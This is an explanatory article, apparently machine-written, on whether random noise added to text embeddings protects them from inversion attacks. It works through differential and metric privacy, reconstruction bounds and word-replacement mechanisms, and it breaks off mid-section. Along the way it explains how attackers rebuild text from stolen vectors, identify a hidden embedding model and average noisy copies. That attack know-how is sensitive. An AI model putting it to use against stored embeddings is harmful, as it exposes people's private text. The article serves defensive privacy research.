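# Does privacy noise in text embeddings survive inversion and reconstruction attacks?

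## Text stored as vectors, and noise as a way to protect it

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model calculates from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The list is a vector, and the numbers in it are its coordinates. Most modern search by meaning uses embeddings. The search engine embeds every document once, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. Chatbots that look up documents before answering work the same way, and so do many programs that sort text into categories.

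People can't read a vector, so companies have often stored or shared vectors when they would have hesitated to do the same with the text. This is a mistake, at least for short texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, embedded 800 short prompts on health topics with a commercial OpenAI model, then rebuilt 47.4% of them from the vectors, word for word apart from capitals and stray spaces. One remedy is to add random noise to each vector before anyone else sees it. The noise must be strong enough to hide the wording but weak enough that search still works, and researchers disagree about whether any amount of noise does both.

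### Embeddings and distance

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table it learned during training, according to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a manual page for vLLM, a program that runs language models. These vectors are called word embeddings, and a token gets the same one wherever it occurs. If the developer has published the model, anyone can download the table.

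A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or passage. Its size depends on the model, not the length of the text. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared 13 open models whose embeddings ranged from 384 to 2,560 numbers. There are far too many possible sentences to list in a table for looking up vectors, so an attacker has to search for the text or train a model to guess it.

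The distance between two vectors serves as a measure of how much their texts differ in meaning. Suppose a toy model used only three numbers and gave "The doctor examined her" the vector (3, 4, 0), "She saw a physician" (4, 3, 0), and "The train was late again" (0, 3, 4). Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. It is √(1 + 1 + 0) ≈ 1.4 between the two medical sentences and √(9 + 1 + 16) ≈ 5.1 between the doctor and train sentences. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. Each vector here has length 5, so the medical pair scores (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96 and the doctor and train sentences score 12/25 = 0.48. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so (6, 8, 0) has a cosine of exactly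 1 with (3, 4, 0) although the two points are 5 apart. Many systems scale every vector to length 1, and then the two measures always rank neighbours the same way, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

Nearby vectors represent similar texts only because developers train the model that way. They take texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the model until the vectors of those texts are closer to each other than to those of unrelated texts. A good search model also has to preserve names and particular words, because people search for them. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trace the privacy problem to this training, which makes embeddings useful but also makes them retain sensitive details.

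### Where other people get hold of the vectors

Embeddings are most commonly stored in a vector database, a service that finds the ones nearest to a query. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the owner of the documents keeps the text and sends only embeddings to the service, which returns the index number of the matching document. Embeddings are also held in caches and sent between the components of larger systems. The threats include outsiders who break in and the operator of the service, who may run it faithfully and still read what passes through it. Deleting embeddings may not help much, since *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that in one common type of vector database, embeddings marked as deleted but not erased remain open to reconstruction.

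Text can also be sent as vectors to hosted language models. NVIDIA's serving software accepts token vectors in place of a written prompt, and *Prompt Embeddings*, the manual page for this feature, lists "Privacy-Preserving AI" among its uses. Its example converts a prompt to vectors with the embedding table of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model whose weights Meta has published, and sends them to the server. Unless noise or some other transformation is applied, whoever runs the server can recover the prompt by matching each vector to its row in the same table. Because the table is public, anyone else who obtains the vectors can do the same.

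Running the first few layers of the model on the user's own machine gives limited protection. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a simple decoder recovered about 59% of tokens from the model's output after two layers, though the test covered only 221 tokens and results varied by ten points between runs. Other designs add noise. In *Split-and-Denoise* (2023), the user adds noise to the token vectors before sending them and removes noise from the answer that comes back. *NOIR* (2026), a paper on private code generation, lists three more systems that add noise to token embeddings.

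Vectors may also be shared as datasets, as when a hospital releases the vectors of its clinical notes for research but withholds the notes. Other researchers will also want the embedding model, since they need it to compare new texts with the old ones. *Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation* (2024) cites a 2021 finding that sharing both the vectors and the model is dangerous, because an adversary with the model can generate as many examples as needed to train a decoder.

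### Differential privacy, ordinary and local

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical account of how much a noisy release can reveal. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T].

Any output would have been almost as likely without that person's true record, and ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. This limit grows exponentially with ε. The probabilities may differ by about 10% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and by a factor of 22,000 at ε = 10.

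In the ordinary, or central, form of differential privacy, a trusted curator collects the true data and adds noise to whatever is released. NIST, the US standards institute, points out a weakness on its privacy blog: people often want differential privacy because they do not trust the collector. The local form needs no curator because each person adds noise before handing over their data. The inequality must hold there for any two values that one person might have had.

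Suppose a health survey asks how many drinks people had last week and caps the answer at 10. One respondent had 3. Her phone adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose scale is the range of answers divided by ε. At ε = 1 the scale is 10, and the phone might send 3 + 9 = 12. Whatever number arrives, its likelihoods under true answers of 0 and 10 differ by a factor of at most 2.7, so a snoop who initially thought 0 and 10 equally likely can become at most 73% sure. At ε = 10 the same snoop could reach 99.995%.

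The survey still gives a rough answer. Averaging 10,000 such reports at ε = 1 gives an error of about 0.14 drinks, while a trusted curator who added noise only to the average could get an error of 0.0014, a hundred times smaller. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide from an open-source privacy project, warns of this loss of accuracy. With only one report, there is no averaging to reduce the noise.

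Under local differential privacy, a person who releases one embedded sentence must make it nearly indistinguishable from every other sentence they could have written. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (Hu, Habernal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I will arrive at 2:00 pm". An observer should be unable to tell it from the same sentence with 4:00 pm, but the strict definition also requires confusion with 100:00 pm, which adds no protection. Metric privacy is popular because it relaxes this requirement, asking for less confusion between texts that are further apart. Hu and colleagues also stress that a guarantee may cover a word, a sentence, or everything a user has written, and that protecting each word separately can still leave the user identifiable from the whole.

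Many experiments on sentence embeddings add noise without stating ε. They add a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. A common choice is σ = 0.01. Wang and colleagues calculate that, over 768 coordinates, this moves the vector by about 0.28, a considerable distance for a vector of length 1.

### What an attacker may hold

Someone who has stolen only vectors could not use any of the six published inversion attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues compared. These attacks rebuild text from its embedding, and each one needs either query access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

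Even if an owner keeps the identity of the model secret, an attacker may be able to work it out from search results. Raelijohn and colleagues built a search system on each of their 13 models, over documents that the attacker also had. The attacker could send queries and see which three documents came back, without order or scores. By running the same query locally on all 13 models, the attacker could rule out every model that returned a different set. All eleven nonsense strings they tried as queries identified the right model. When the system refused to return documents with a cosine below 0.5, the nonsense strings stopped working, but 580 of 7,433 ordinary questions still identified the model. The method works only if the true model is on the attacker's list.

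One of the six attacks uses a small set of leaked pairs to train a stand-in for the embedding model, so it never needs to query the original.

Attacks usually assume that the attacker can query the embedding model, which is cheap. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding 5 million passages with OpenAI's model at $35 in 2023. An attacker with this access can make training pairs at will, and can check a guess by embedding the candidate text and comparing the result with the stolen vector. Morris and colleagues reckon that if the cosine similarity is exactly 1, the candidate is the original. Noise spoils this check because even the original text no longer scores 1.

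Attackers also differ in what they know about the noise. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) lets the attacker run the clean embedding model, which is realistic when the model is public, while the stolen vectors carry noise. Wang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker who can query only the noisy version. Even this attacker can measure σ. Ten queries with the same text return ten slightly different vectors, and for a 768-number embedding their spread gives σ with a standard error under 1%. This doesn't remove the noise from the victim's vector, because the attacker has only one noisy copy of it, but it tells the attacker what kind of noise to train against. An attack built with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. The differential privacy bound holds whatever the attacker knows beforehand, but noise chosen because it defeated an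 earlier attack has no such guarantee.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Suppose the original sentence is "Anna has taken insulin every day since March", and four attacks return the texts below. The scores ignore capitals.

| Rebuilt text | Words recovered, any order | F1 | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma has taken insulin every day since March | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.84 | no |
| Since March Anna has been on daily insulin | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0 | no |
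| March insulin since Anna day taken every has | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0 | no |
| Anna insulin | 2 of 8 | 0.40 | 0 | no |

The token recovery rate is the share of the original tokens that the attack gets right. Some papers count a token only if it is in the correct position, which would give the scrambled third text a score of zero. Others, such as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), count it anywhere. F1 also penalises wrong guesses. It combines recall (the share of original words found) with precision (the share of guessed words that are right) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). "Anna insulin" has perfect precision and a recall of a quarter, so its F1 is 0.40.

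BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, is higher when the rebuilt text keeps the original word order. It is the geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in the rebuilt text that also occur in the original, reduced if the rebuilt text is too short. For the first text, these shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, so its BLEU is the fourth root of one half. The others contain no matching run of four and get zero, although some versions of the formula give them a score above zero.

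Anna would rank these texts in nearly the reverse order. The only text that gets her name wrong has the highest BLEU score, while the one in the bottom row reveals her secret in two words. Published scores have the same problem. Elaasar and Lopes warn that none of their measures counts recovered names or numbers. BLEU scores from different papers also aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues score each sentence, while Elaasar and Lopes score the whole test set at once.

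The last common measure, the cosine between the embeddings of the rebuilt and original texts, is the least reliable guide to whether anyone could read the result. In one example from Morris and colleagues, the attack returned a painter's biography with the wrong birthday and birthplace, yet the cosine was 0.99. Zhang and colleagues' attack builds a text word by word, keeping the continuations that raise the cosine at each step, and does not require the result to be English. From the embedding of an email about St. Lucie County, whose sender was printing something and was excited about a picture making money, it produced "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!" Over a set of such emails, the cosine averaged 0.89 and F1 only 0.22, yet GPT-4 judged that 92% of the reconstructions leaked something about the original.

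Wang and colleagues ran the same attack on noisy embeddings from the GTE model and got a cosine of 0.96 with a BLEU of 0.01. Their own attack had a lower cosine, 0.86, but a higher BLEU, 0.32. An embedding model maps many strings, both sensible sentences and nonsense, to nearly the same vector, so an attack that only tries to match the vector will often return nonsense. Morris and colleagues found that cosine and BLEU rise together, but their attack generates text with a model trained on real text, which keeps its output sensible.

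A low BLEU score is therefore weak evidence that noise protects the text, especially if the attack was not designed for noisy vectors. The first question is whether the noise holds against an attacker who expects it. The second, harder question is whether the same noise can protect the text while leaving the vectors useful to an outside inspector who has permission to see them. Suppose volunteers let a regulator examine text they contributed to an AI system's training data, but only as noisy embeddings. The vectors must be clear enough to show what sort of data went in, and the volunteers need grounds to believe that neither the regulator nor anyone who steals the vectors from it can read their words. Whether the noise can meet both needs depends on the answer to the first question.

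## What metric privacy promises and how much noise it needs

Metric privacy, also written d_X privacy, is the guarantee researchers most often attach to noise on text. The limit it places on an attacker depends on ε and on the distances between vectors. For noise as weak as σ = 0.01, that limit is too loose to rule out any attack.

### From maps to sentences

Ordinary differential privacy gives every pair of inputs the same protection. In *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics*, Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013) argued that protection should depend on how far apart the inputs are. You might not mind if a service knows you are in Paris rather than New York, but you might mind a great deal if it knows you are at the Moulin Rouge rather than in your office at the Place d'Italie.

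Other computer scientists had already built distances into differential privacy, to prove that programs were private and to define fair treatment of similar people. The 2013 paper explained how this change affects the protection of secrets and how much it reduces the noise. In one example, an analyst wants to publish the earliest date on which any member of a group joined a social network, and the possible dates span about 5,000 days. Ordinary differential privacy requires enough noise to hide a change of 5,000 days in one person's date. If hiding each date to within about 5 days is enough, the noise can be a thousand times smaller.

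The definition changes one term in the formula for local differential privacy. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-metric privacy if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Metric privacy becomes ordinary local differential privacy when all pairs of different inputs are at distance 1, as Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes point out in *1-Diffractor* (2024). The distance has to be a true metric, which means among other things that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Euclidean distance qualifies, but one minus the cosine does not. For vectors at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the two 45° steps add up to 0.59, while the direct distance from 0° to 90° is 1.

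*Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) turned the idea into a method for hiding a phone user's exact location. A user in Paris who wants a list of nearby restaurants sends the service a position with random noise added. The protection is strong between positions one kilometre apart, but between positions a thousand kilometres apart it is weak enough for the service to tell that the user is in Paris rather than London.

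Local differential privacy has the same problem with words as with places. It would spread the probability over the whole vocabulary, leaving almost none for the few words with a similar meaning. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) replaces positions on a map with word vectors and defines d as the Euclidean distance between them. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to whole sentences, so d is the distance between two sentence vectors.

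### What an attacker can learn

Suppose an attacker has narrowed a text down to two candidates, x and x′, and then steals the noisy vector. By Bayes' rule, the new odds in favour of x are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the vector's probability if the text was x to its probability if the text was x′. Metric privacy caps this ratio at e^(ε·d), so the odds between the two texts can shift by at most that factor in either direction, whatever the attacker knew beforehand and however much computing power they have.

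If ε = 2 and two texts have vectors 0.5 apart, then ε·d is 1, and the limits are the same as in the drinks survey at ε = 1. Any output is at most 2.7 times as likely for one text as for the other, and an attacker who started with even odds can become at most 73% certain. An attacker who gave x a 10% chance can reach at most 23%. The same limit applies to each of ten equally likely candidates if all are within 0.5 of each other. If the two texts were 2 apart, the same ε would allow a factor of 55, and the attacker could go from even odds to 98%.

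Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved a general version. If an attacker already knows that the secret lies in some set, the largest distance between two members of the set limits what the attacker can learn about which member it is. An attacker who knows less to begin with may learn much more. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows only that a user is at an airport, and who can then work out the exact place from a noisy position that reveals the city.

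Metric privacy protects a text's exact wording better than its subject, though the subject is what many people want to keep secret. For example, an attacker might know that a patient's note concerns either a broken wrist or a miscarriage. The two subjects are presumably far apart in the embedding space, so even a rough vector would show which one the note is about.

### Processing, repetition and longer texts

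If a program computes something from the noisy vector without seeing the original, the result meets the same privacy bound, because any event involving the result is also an event involving the vector. This property, called post-processing, lets a defender round the vector or replace it with the nearest word without weakening the guarantee. It also limits attackers. A neural network trained to remove noise cannot push the odds past e^(ε·d), so it can succeed only where ε·d is large enough to allow it.

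The proof assumes perfect random numbers. Andrés and colleagues warn that computers store positions and noise with finite precision, which weakens the guarantee, and they show how to restore it with a somewhat larger ε.

Releasing more vectors weakens the guarantee. When a defender publishes two vectors with independent noise, the two ratios multiply, so their exponents add. This is called composition. *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that if each of m words gets its own noise at ε, the sentence as a whole gets only an mε guarantee. Feyisetan and colleagues keep ε fixed and add up the distances between matching words. This is more exact because two sentences that differ in one word are then only as far apart as those two words.

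The privacy guarantee weakens when a word repeats. If a patient's name occurs five times in a letter, the attacker gets five noisy vectors for the same name. With ε = 2 and two possible names 0.5 apart, the limit on how much the attacker's odds can change grows from a factor of e to e⁵, about 148, so the attacker can go from 50% to 99.3% confidence in one name. Meisenbacher and colleagues mention that adding noise word by word also reveals the number of words, whatever the value of ε.

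Adding fresh noise to the same sentence embedding each time has the same effect. An attacker who collects k noisy copies of one vector can average them, which partly cancels the random errors and reduces the noise by a factor of √k. A hundred copies cut it to a tenth. A service that adds new noise for every request is therefore much less private than one that adds noise once, stores the noisy vector and always returns it.

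### Drawing the noise

The usual way to obtain metric privacy is to add multivariate Laplace noise, in which the probability density of a noise vector z is proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is its length. If the released vector is y, the noise has length ‖y − x‖ when the true vector is x and ‖y − x′‖ when it is x′. These lengths differ by at most the distance d between x and x′, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^(ε·d), as metric privacy requires.

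A program can draw the noise for an embedding of n numbers in three steps:

1. Draw n numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them all by the length of the vector they form. This gives a random direction.
2. Draw a length from a gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε.
3. Multiply the direction by the length and add the result to the embedding.

The length of the noise follows a gamma distribution because any single point becomes less likely the further it is from the centre, but there are many more points further out, since the surface of an n-dimensional sphere of radius r grows as r^(n−1). The length averages n/ε, with a standard deviation of √n/ε. On a map, with n = 2 and ε = 1, it averages 2 units and varies a lot. In 768 dimensions with the same ε, it averages 768 units and almost always falls between 680 and 860. By a formula that Asghar and colleagues prove, the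 chance that it exceeds its average by 20% is less than one in 700,000.

Adding one-dimensional Laplace noise to each coordinate separately gives a guarantee for the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. In 768 dimensions, this distance can be nearly 28 times the Euclidean distance, so the method is not a substitute for noise calibrated to Euclidean distance.

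### A worked example with σ = 0.01

Two sentence embeddings with 768 dimensions, length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 are √(2 − 1.6) ≈ 0.63 apart. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 in each dimension moves a vector by about σ√768 ≈ 0.28, nearly half that distance, so it appears to offer considerable protection.

But the noise points in a random direction, and in 768 dimensions hardly any of it lies along the line between the two sentences' embeddings. Along that line, the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the embeddings are 63 standard deviations apart. The attacker's best strategy is to pick whichever candidate is nearer to the noisy vector. This fails only if the noise moves the vector more than halfway toward the wrong candidate, which has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁹.

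A longer list of candidates would hardly help the defender. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word strings from a vocabulary of 50,000. If an attacker could compare the noisy vector with all of them, and every wrong string were at least 0.63 from the right one, the chance of a mistake would still be below 10⁻¹²⁴. No attacker can search that many strings. But at this noise level, attackers are likely to mistake a text for one on another subject only if they fail to come up with the right candidate, and attacks trained on noisy vectors are good at finding promising ones.

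The noise hides only very small differences. If the two candidates have a cosine similarity of 0.995, their embeddings are 0.1 apart and the attacker chooses wrongly about once in 3.5 million tries. The attacker's accuracy falls to 75% only when the cosine similarity is above 0.9999, where the two embeddings are nearly identical.

For Laplace noise to have the same average length, n/ε must be 0.28, which gives ε ≈ 2,770. For the two sentences 0.63 apart, ε·d is then about 1,750. The guarantee is valid but has no practical use, because it allows the odds to shift by a factor of e¹⁷⁵⁰, a number with about 760 digits.

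The table shows what happens to the same two sentences as the noise grows.

| σ of Gaussian noise | Length of noise | Attacker's accuracy between the two sentences | ε of Laplace noise with the same length | Shift in odds that this ε permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | practically 100% | 2,770 | e¹⁷⁵⁰ |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 99.9% | 277 | e¹⁷⁵ |
| 0.5 | 14 | 74% | 55 | e³⁵ |
| 5 | 139 | 53% | 5.5 | 33 |
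| 17.5 | 485 | 51% | 1.6 | 2.7 |

In the lower rows, the attacker is much less accurate than the guarantee allows. At σ = 0.5 the attacker is right only three times in four, yet the guarantee for Laplace noise of the same length permits a factor of e³⁵. In many dimensions, long Laplace noise behaves almost exactly like Gaussian noise of the same length, so the gap isn't due to Laplace noise being worse. The gap arises because the guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the noise points straight away from the other candidate, and in 768 dimensions this practically never happens. A huge ε therefore means the guarantee gives no assurance that an attack will fail, but it doesn't prove that the attack will work.

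Either way, noise that confuses an attacker is many times longer than the embedding. A search engine that compares a clean query with noisy documents gets an error of σ in each cosine, so at σ = 0.5 it couldn't reliably tell a document that scores 0.8 from one that scores 0.6. Averages over many texts are affected much less, and over 10,000 documents the same error shrinks to 0.005.

### What Gaussian noise guarantees

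Gaussian noise does not satisfy metric privacy for any ε. For two candidates at distance d, the odds shift by a factor whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean d²/(2σ²) and standard deviation d/σ. A normal variable has no upper limit, so the factor has none either.

The usual remedy is to add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality, which gives (ε, δ) privacy. Here δ is roughly the probability of an output for which the ordinary bound fails. *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning* (Mukherjee and Lokam, 2023) extends this definition to metric privacy. The standard formula, which holds when the exponent ε·d is below 1, requires σ to be at least d × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (ε·d). With δ = 10⁻⁵ and an exponent just under 1, the two sentences 0.63 apart need σ ≈ 3.1, which means noise of length 85. Laplace noise would need a length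 of about 485 for the same exponent, so the allowance cuts the noise nearly sixfold.

σ = 0.01 is still about 300 times too small. Claiming the same exponent with that σ would require a δ of almost 1, which means the guarantee could fail almost every time.

A small δ can also be too large when there are many people. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) restates a bound by Cohen and Nissim on an attacker's chance of finding a description that fits exactly one person in a dataset of n people. Under ordinary (ε, δ) privacy, that chance is at most n(e^ε × w + δ), where w is the largest chance the description may have of fitting a random person. With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁵, the nδ term alone is 10, so the bound gives no guarantee, because a probability can never exceed 1. A defender therefore needs a δ well below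 1/n.

### Why values of ε cannot be compared

In metric privacy, ε is defined per unit of distance, so its value depends on the unit. Andrés and colleagues note that an ε of 0.1 per metre is the same as 100 per kilometre. Similarly, a developer who multiplied every embedding coordinate by 10 would have to divide ε by 10 to keep the same protection.

The protection a given ε provides depends on the embedding model, because models can place the same two sentences at different distances. If one model puts them 0.6 apart and another 0.3, the exponent in the privacy bound is twice as large for the first. The noise also grows with the number of dimensions. At ε = 100, its average length is 3.8 for an embedding of 384 numbers and 25.6 for one of 2,560, although both embeddings may have length 1.

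The ε in metric privacy also can't be compared directly with the ε in ordinary differential privacy. Mukherjee and Lokam report that most practical deployments of ordinary differential privacy treat values from 2 to 4 as private enough, but a value of 4 in metric privacy could be stronger or weaker than this. Feyisetan and colleagues say they don't claim privacy in the classical sense. Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so for them ε-metric privacy implies ordinary local differential privacy with 2ε. An ε of 2,770 therefore becomes 5,540. A defender could also scale the noise to the largest distance between vectors, which would restore the ordinary guarantee. Asghar and colleagues observe that the methods for text don't do this because they aim only to hide a word among its neighbours.

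Changing the distance changes the meaning of ε, even within one model. Tsai and colleagues put more noise on the coordinates that reveal a secret chosen by the user, such as names, and less on the others. They state the guarantee in a distance rescaled to match this noise and call it comparable to the Euclidean guarantee at the same ε, up to constant factors. Those factors can be very large. The method can scale the noise on a coordinate down to a thousandth, so for two texts whose embeddings differ only in that coordinate, the exponent in the privacy bound is a thousand times the Euclidean one. This is intentional, because the user didn't ask to hide that difference, but the two guarantees are not interchangeable.

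Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan (2021), in *TEM*, call the comparison of methods with different distances an open problem. Even when both ε and the distance are the same, one method may damage the text more than another, because ε is only an upper limit on what leaks. They tested two ways of replacing words in film reviews, both at ε = 2 with Euclidean distance, and trained a classifier on the altered reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable. An attack to identify which reviews the classifier was trained on did no better than chance with either method, but the classifier was right 52% of the time with the older method and 75% with the newer.

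### Bounds on rebuilding the text

People who hand over their text will want to know how likely it is that someone can rebuild it. A limit on how much the odds between two candidates can change doesn't answer this directly. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) found a way to get from such a limit to the likelihood of reconstruction. They studied models trained on private data, and assumed an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to rebuild the missing one.

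Their definition counts an attack as successful if its error, under a chosen measure, is at most a tolerance η. Mukherjee and Lokam illustrate the need for a tolerance with Bill Gates, whose wealth is public knowledge to within a billion dollars or so, while an estimate within a hundred dollars would be invasive. The definition also uses the attacker's prior, which is the probability they assigned to each possible record before the attack. The error measure, tolerance and prior determine κ, the chance that the best guess made from the prior alone succeeds. Balle and colleagues proved that under ε-differential privacy no attack succeeds with a probability above κ × e^ε.

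The same argument works for metric privacy. Suppose all the texts the attacker considers possible lie within a distance D of each other. If the defender replaced the true text with one fixed text from this set before adding the noise, the attacker's guess would be independent of the true text and would succeed with probability at most κ. Using the true text instead changes the probability of any guess by a factor of at most e^(ε·D), so the real attack succeeds with probability at most κ × e^(ε·D).

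If the secret is one of 1,000 equally likely names, κ is 0.1%. The attacker then succeeds at most 0.27% of the time with ε·D = 1, and at most 15% with ε·D = 5. Above 6.9, the bound exceeds 100%. Longer secrets allow a larger ε. For a string of 20 words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound stays below 100% as long as ε·D is below 216. For vectors of length 1, where D can be as large as 2, ε must therefore be below 108, whereas noise of the same length as that from σ = 0.01 has an ε of 2,770. Real sentences are far easier to guess than random strings, so their threshold is lower.

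For Gaussian noise, Balle and colleagues show that the success rate is at most e^(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²) as long as ρ, which here equals D²/(2σ²), is below ln(1/κ). With a million equally likely texts (κ = 10⁻⁶), D = 2 and σ = 1.41, ρ is 1 and the bound is 0.06%, or about one in 1,600. The corresponding bound for Laplace noise of the same length would have a factor of e³⁹ and be useless. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) treats the attack as a statistical test between two explanations of the output, which lowers the Gaussian bound to 0.04%. This noise level therefore gives a real guarantee against a realistic sort of guessing, but the noise is 39 times as long as the embedding.

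Balle and colleagues also found that weak privacy can prevent reconstruction. When they trained image classifiers with differential privacy, even a large ε defeated their reconstruction attack with almost no loss of accuracy. They attribute this to the attacker's uncertainty about a high-dimensional target. If the attacker knows only that the target is a vector of length at most 1, the chance of success is negligible when ε grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. This protection is much weaker for text. Someone who steals a sentence embedding knows that it came from a sentence, and usually knows the language and perhaps the subject, which leaves only a tiny part of the space of vectors to consider.

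Mukherjee and Lokam derived a bound for metric privacy itself. If an attacker sees k separate releases of a vector with n numbers, the attacker's squared error must, for some vectors, be at least of the order of n/(kε²). With n = 768, ε = 2,770 and one release, this is about 0.0001. Ignoring a constant factor, the attacker could therefore get within 0.01 of the true vector without contradicting the theorem, while a different sentence may be 0.63 away. With Laplace noise, an attacker who simply averages the k copies has a larger squared error of n(n + 1)/(kε²), about n times the bound. But an attacker with a list of plausible sentences doesn't need an accurate vector, because they can pick the nearest sentence and recover the original exactly.

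There is some disagreement about how well these numbers measure privacy. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) cautions that the tolerance and the success rate may mean little in isolation, because both depend heavily on the data and on the measure of error. For example, a 5% bound on an attack's success rate is reassuring if a blind guess succeeds 4% of the time, but alarming if a blind guess succeeds once in a billion. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) protects a record only among alternatives within a chosen radius. Shrinking the radius makes the data more useful but does not by itself improve the bound on reconstruction, because the designer reduces the noise in proportion.

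A more serious weakness is that the bound can hold even when an attacker reconstructs a rare record very well. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) credits this point to Cohen and colleagues. Suppose half the messages in a collection read "OK, thanks". A blind guess of "OK, thanks" is right half the time, so κ is 50%, and with ε·D = 1 the bound is above 100%. An attack could then recover every unusual message, including the only one that mentions a diagnosis, without violating the bound. The 2025 paper avoids this by comparing each attempted reconstruction with the chance of guessing that particular record blind.

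## Adding noise to word vectors and choosing a replacement word

A defender can add noise to the vectors of individual words and then convert the noisy vectors back into words, so the output is still text. Many researchers use this approach, and metric privacy has become their predominant guarantee, according to *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025). Most of their methods derive from the mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues, which later papers call MADLIB.

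### Four steps for each word

The mechanism needs a table of word vectors and a value of ε. It handles each word of the text separately:

1. Look up the word's vector in the table.
2. Add multivariate Laplace noise, whose average length is n/ε for a vector of n numbers.
3. Find the word in the table whose vector is nearest to the noisy point.
4. Write that word in place of the original.

The third step is needed because the noisy point almost never coincides with a word. It uses only the noisy point, so it is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Because this step outputs words, a company can easily install the mechanism as a filter in front of software that expects ordinary text. Feyisetan and colleagues had in mind a trusted curator who collects users' words and wants to pass them to an analyst in readable form.

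To help people choose ε, Feyisetan and colleagues ran the mechanism 1,000 times on each word and measured plausible deniability by counting how often the word came out unchanged and how many different words came out. With 50-dimensional vectors and ε = 5, no word came out unchanged more than 500 times, and every word produced at least 300 different outputs. Neither count measures whether the replacements are related to the original word.

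In their tests, a classifier trained on altered text lost less than 2% in performance on simple two-way judgements, such as whether a film review is favourable. The noise did the most harm to answering questions about insurance.

### A clinic note at ε = 10

Asghar and colleagues ran the mechanism on a short clinic note with ε = 10, using 100-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a public table of word vectors. They did not change the commas and full stops.

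| Original | Output |
|---|---|
| Maria Gonzalez, a patient at Riverside Clinic, | maria carvalho, full patient raised bottomland clinic, |
| was diagnosed with depression on March 5, 2023. | was diagnosed with evanston on 8 4, 2028. |
| She currently lives at 789 Oak Drive, San Francisco. | she represent lives ' 789 poplar drive, st. antonio. |
| Maria has been prescribed medication | maria deeply were prescribed medication |
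| and is undergoing weekly therapy sessions. | deadlock subject undergone quiz therapy approaches. |

Of the 35 words, 15 were unchanged, including the patient's first name, her house number, "medication" and "therapy". The diagnosis disappeared, though the remaining words give some indication of it. About half of the 20 replacements are recognisably related to the originals, and most of those are names and numbers. Gonzalez became Carvalho, for example, and Oak became Poplar. The other replacements are unrelated, such as "quiz" for "weekly".

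Asghar and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar. It produced a fluent paragraph in which the diagnosis was made in Evanston and the treatment included cognitive therapy. Neither detail was in the original, and a reader of the fluent version could not tell which details were true.

### The same word or an unrelated one

One would expect the mechanism to return the original word most often, and other words less often the further they are from it. Ordinary Laplace noise on a single number works like this. Asghar and colleagues added it to 400,000 and rounded the result. As ε rose, the outputs moved from distant numbers to numbers within 100 of 400,000, and then to 400,000 itself.

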